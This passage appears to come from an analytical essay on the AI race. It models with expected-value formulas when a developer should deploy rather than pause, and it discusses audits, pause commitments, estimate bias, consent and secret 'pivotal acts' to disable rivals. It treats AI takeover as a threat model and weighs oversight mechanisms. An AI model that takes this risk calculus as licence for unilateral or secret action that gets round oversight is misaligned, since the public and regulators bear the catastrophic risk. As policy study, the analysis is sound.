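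The first condition requires both that a rival is likely enough to deploy first and that its deployment would be worse, because neither is enough alone. In the worked example, the chance that a rival deploys first has to be above 21% even if the rival's success would be worth nothing. If the rival's deployment would be about as good, the developer has no reason to hurry, even when the rival is certain to deploy first. Evidence about the rival's speed would include its computing power, its chip purchases and the quality of its latest models. To show that the rival's deployment would be worse, the developer would need evidence of careless conduct or of what the rival intends to do with its power.

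A safety advantage means that the developer's own system is less likely to cause a catastrophe than the rival's. The advantage is ten percentage points in the example, and five would be too few. To establish that it has such an advantage, a developer would need the same assessors to run the same tests on both companies' systems and compare how each company had responded to earlier failures. Comparing its own policies with a rival's mistakes wouldn't be enough. The necessary evidence is scarce, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that without shared assessment, outsiders can't easily compare safety practices across organisations.

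The third condition is needed because the margins are narrow. In the example, a developer that estimates its own risk at 30% when the true figure is 35% will make the wrong choice. An outside check would need assessors who can see unpublished results, can publish what they find and do not lose money if they find a problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports evidence that third parties already find faults that developers then repair. But finding faults is easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe, so the assessors should also report how uncertain they are.

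A lead gives the developer some time in which rivals are unlikely to overtake it. If it pauses for three months and safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year, the rate Bostrom assumes for the start of a pause, the 30% risk falls to about 22%. Pausing is better than deploying immediately unless the chance of losing first place during those three months is above 26%. Someone who defends a risky plan because the developer is ahead must therefore explain why the developer won't use its lead to pause first.

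The working notes for *AI 2040* describe a possible plan in which the leading company would pause once its AIs were capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, and would work on making them trustworthy. The pause would use up most of the company's lead, but leave enough time for the AIs to work safely after they took over the research. Evidence of a real commitment would include a published trigger for the pause, computing power reserved for safety work, and a record of earlier pauses. The notes predict that companies will instead push capabilities past such thresholds too quickly.

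The fifth condition adds another alternative to the comparison, which is to try for an agreement. Suppose an agreement would cut the chance that a rival goes first from 50% to 10%. Holding back would then be worth 0.84. If a failed attempt would not change the value of holding back, trying for an agreement is better than deploying now when the attempt has at least a 12% chance of success. If failure would lower that value by 0.05, the attempt needs about a 33% chance.

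People disagree about how damaging a failed agreement would be. A race after a collapsed slowdown would probably be faster, but the reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* doubts that speed is such a major cause of risk. A government could show that no agreement is feasible only if it had made a serious offer that the other side refused, or had found that inspectors could not detect violations.

The ability to stop can be worth more than everything else in the example. Suppose the 30% risk is an average, and half of systems like this one carry a 10% risk and the other half a 50% risk. Deploying regardless is worth 0.70. A test that could tell the two kinds apart would add nothing if the developer deployed anyway, but if the developer held back the dangerous systems, the plan would be worth about 0.79, assuming that holding back is still worth 0.68. Even a test that missed half the dangerous systems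 would raise the plan's value to about 0.75.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) lists rules that would make a commitment to stop credible. They include fixed risk thresholds at which development must halt, emergency pauses that either technical staff or leaders can call, and checkpoints where the project must present a safety case before continuing. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model. Companies may not adopt such rules by themselves. According to *Ten people on the inside*, competitive pressure is pretty likely to keep developers from meeting a full safety-case standard.

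The developer's choice also depends on what it learns about the risks. A bad test result for its own system raises only *a*, which is a reason to hold back. A disaster elsewhere that shows AI in general to be more dangerous raises both *a* and *c*, so a developer that expects its rival to deploy regardless may not slow down. Tan similarly expects the race to continue after smaller disasters, because the winner would still take nearly everything.

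### How far the published estimates disagree

Estimates of the danger differ by far more than the two percentage points that separate the options in the example. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 10% or less, while the estimates in *AI 2040* for a race at nearly full speed range from 45% to 90%. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

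There are fewer estimates of the risk after a long wait. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026, gives Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of a total catastrophe under Plan A as roughly 15%, compared with Lifland's 28% for a takeover.

The table shows how likely a rival must be to deploy first for deploying now to be the better choice. It assumes that the rival's system is as dangerous as the developer's and that delay causes a 2% loss. The 3% in the first row is an assumption, and the second row uses Lifland's 28%.

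| Source of the estimate | Risk now | Risk after waiting | Deploy if *b* is above (*v* = 0.8) | Deploy if *b* is above (*v* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | 10% | 3% | 22% | 10% |
| Greenblatt | 45% | 28% | 59% | 36% |
| Lifland | 75% | 28% | 90% | 78% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 15% | 97% | 94% |

These estimates measure slightly different things, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, they show that the people most worried about AI have the least reason to race, because a rushed deployment would probably fail no matter who carried it out. Those who think the danger is small have more reason to care about who wins.

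According to 80,000 Hours, the scenario's authors see a 5–20% chance that something like their slowdown will happen. If a rival were sure to deploy first without such a slowdown, *b* would be between 80% and 95%. Three people who worked on the scenario could then reach different conclusions from the same formula. With *v* at 0.8, deploying now would be the better choice on Greenblatt's estimate and holding back would be better on Kokotajlo's, while either could be better on Lifland's.

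That doesn't mean Greenblatt should support a race. The 5–20% is a forecast of what governments will do, and the chance would be higher if the American government seriously tried. There are also alternatives to a full-speed race that need no agreement. By Lifland's estimates, for example, the expected value rises from 0.25 to 0.40 if a leading company uses part of its lead to work on safety.

The loss from delay matters more when the wait is long. If only people alive today count, and 2.5% of them die each year, a ten-year delay loses about 22% of the value. With Greenblatt's risk estimate and *v* at 0.8, deploying now would then be better if a rival had even a 10% chance of going first. With Lifland's estimate, the threshold would fall only from 90% to 86%.

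### Biased estimates

The people who know most about a system usually work for the company that wants to deploy it. *Frontier AI Auditing* advises against relying on their assessment alone, because developers can't fully anticipate the outside risks of what they build and their incentives conflict with cautious judgement. Safety teams may face pressure to test fewer things or approve a system early to meet a launch date.

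The same incentive can distort a developer's estimate of every number in the formula. A developer that wants to deploy has an incentive to believe that its own system is safe, that its rival is careless and close behind, and that the rival's success would be worth little. Each error may be small, but all of them favour deploying. Suppose the developer uses the numbers in the worked example, but the true values are 35% for *a*, 40% for *b*, 35% for *c* and 0.9 for *v*. It will think deploying is two points better than holding back. Deploying is actually worth 0.65 and holding back 0.76, so deploying is 11 points worse.

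States have a similar problem. Rendall and colleagues cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American actors created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Some of these people probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating deliberately. Much of the lobbying for policies to outpace China comes from the technology industry, which would benefit from them. Rendall and colleagues compare this to past arms races, in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

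Bias can also favour caution. A rival has reason to exaggerate the danger of a competitor's launch, and an assessor may fear blame for approving a disaster more than blame for a delay. Outsiders therefore need to show their reasoning too. As a precaution, the developer could ask whether deploying would still be better using informed critics' estimates. It could also test whether it is really relying on the evidence by asking whether it would accept the same evidence from a rival that claimed to be the safer developer.

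The unilateralist's curse is a reason to correct the estimate further if other developers could have done the same thing and chose not to.

### Whether a good expected value is enough

The formula compares outcomes but doesn't account for who causes them or who agreed to the risk. In the worked example, a developer would expose everyone to a 30% chance of catastrophe for a gain of two points, most of which depends on its own opinion of its rival. Nobody has consulted the people who rate the rival's success more highly, and they would reject the plan.

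*Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) argues that people who want to build AGI should have to show that the risks are manageable, rather than opponents having to show that they aren't. Its reason is that general intelligence may be less valuable for a species' long-term survival than people assume. It does not conclude that AGI development should be forbidden.

Waiting is usually easier to reverse than deployment, so even someone unconvinced by the evolutionary argument has a reason to put the burden of proof on deployment and to favour waiting when the two options look about equally good. This reason is weaker if a rival is about to deploy, because waiting may then be irreversible too.

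The working notes for *AI 2040* raise a harder objection. They consider whether a responsible company should stop making its systems more capable and let others overtake it, and suggest that people may later see this as obviously right. They compare this to refusing to take part in the Holocaust, even though less scrupulous people would have stepped in. The comparison is imperfect because a developer hopes to prevent harm, while a participant in genocide intends it. But it shows that an act can be inexcusable even if someone else would have done it.

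A developer might reply that avoiding wrongdoing is worth little if everyone dies as a result. This argument is persuasive if the rival's deployment would almost certainly be a catastrophe and the developer's own would probably succeed, but much less so if the risks differ by two percentage points. A good expected value is therefore necessary but not sufficient to justify a risky plan. The smaller the gain and the more time there is to ask people, the less excuse a developer has for acting without their consent.

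### A state race

The strongest argument for a state race is that *v* may be low, because a victory for an authoritarian rival might lead to permanent tyranny. If *v* is 0.5 and the other numbers in the example are unchanged, deploying now is better once the rival has at least a 31% chance of going first. But the danger of a coup at home also lowers the value of American success, which brings *v* closer to 1.

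A race between states can also cause a war. If racing carries even a 3% chance of a catastrophic war, its value in the original example falls from 0.70 to just under 0.68, slightly less than the value of holding back. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. They also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips.

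Aschenbrenner, who argues for racing, wants the United States to stay far enough ahead to "cash in" part of its lead for alignment work, and then to oversee an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes the government cares about safety. They think the Trump administration, which says it wants "global AI dominance", has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

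On present evidence, an American race therefore doesn't meet the first, fourth or fifth condition. The case for racing would be much stronger if there were proof that China had a secret and careless programme close to success, and if China also refused inspections. Even then, joint safety research might be worthwhile. Rendall and colleagues think it could succeed where other cooperation failed, and it would reduce the danger whichever country went first.

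### A company

A leading American company's closest rival is usually another American company, so *v* may be almost 1 and the safety advantage small. Suppose the rival's success is worth as much as the company's own, and the rival's deployment carries a 33% risk instead of the example's 40%. With the other numbers unchanged, deploying now is better only if the rival has at least an 86% chance of going first. A chance that high is plausible if the company would have to wait a year to get the full safety benefit.

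Deploying immediately is still unlikely to be the best choice, because the company can take a shorter pause. If a three-month pause reduces its own risk to 22%, the chance of losing first place would have to be above 72% for immediate deployment to be better. A company with a lead of several months should therefore use at least part of it to pause.

A company that uses its lead on safety work may still be unable to deploy safely. The working notes for *AI 2040* assume a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months, and they still call an AI takeover arguably the most likely outcome. They describe letting rivals overtake the company as a serious alternative. The company could then put all its resources into safety and give the results to whoever deployed first, and its sacrifice would also show governments how worried it was. This would be at least as good as deploying if the rival's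 success was worth as much as the company's own and the shared research made the rival equally safe.

The obvious objection is that rivals might not use the research, or might use it badly. According to the notes, this is plausible but also convenient for a company to believe, and chief executives will probably reject the proposal because they want to stay ahead.

### A unilateral deployment

A developer considering a pivotal act usually expects the alternative to be terrible. If that expectation is correct, acting can be the better choice even at the 55% total risk of catastrophe in the earlier example. Suppose that a rival's deployment would carry a 95% risk, that a rival's success would be worth as much as the developer's own, and that waiting would reduce the developer's risk to 20%. With a 2% loss from delay, acting now is better if a rival has at least a 46% chance of going first.

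But the answer depends almost entirely on *c*. If the rival's deployment would carry a 30% risk, the act is wrong even if the rival is certain to be first, because 0.70 is better than 0.45.

A secret plan to disable rivals is also unlikely to meet the other conditions. Independent assessors can't check the estimate for a plan they don't know about, and rivals can't offer an agreement in response to an undisclosed threat. The developer could still cancel the plan after a bad test, but might be unable to stop once the act had begun. A publicly authorised emergency action, with outside review and a chance for rivals to accept inspections first, would meet more of the conditions, and the decision would no longer be one developer's alone.
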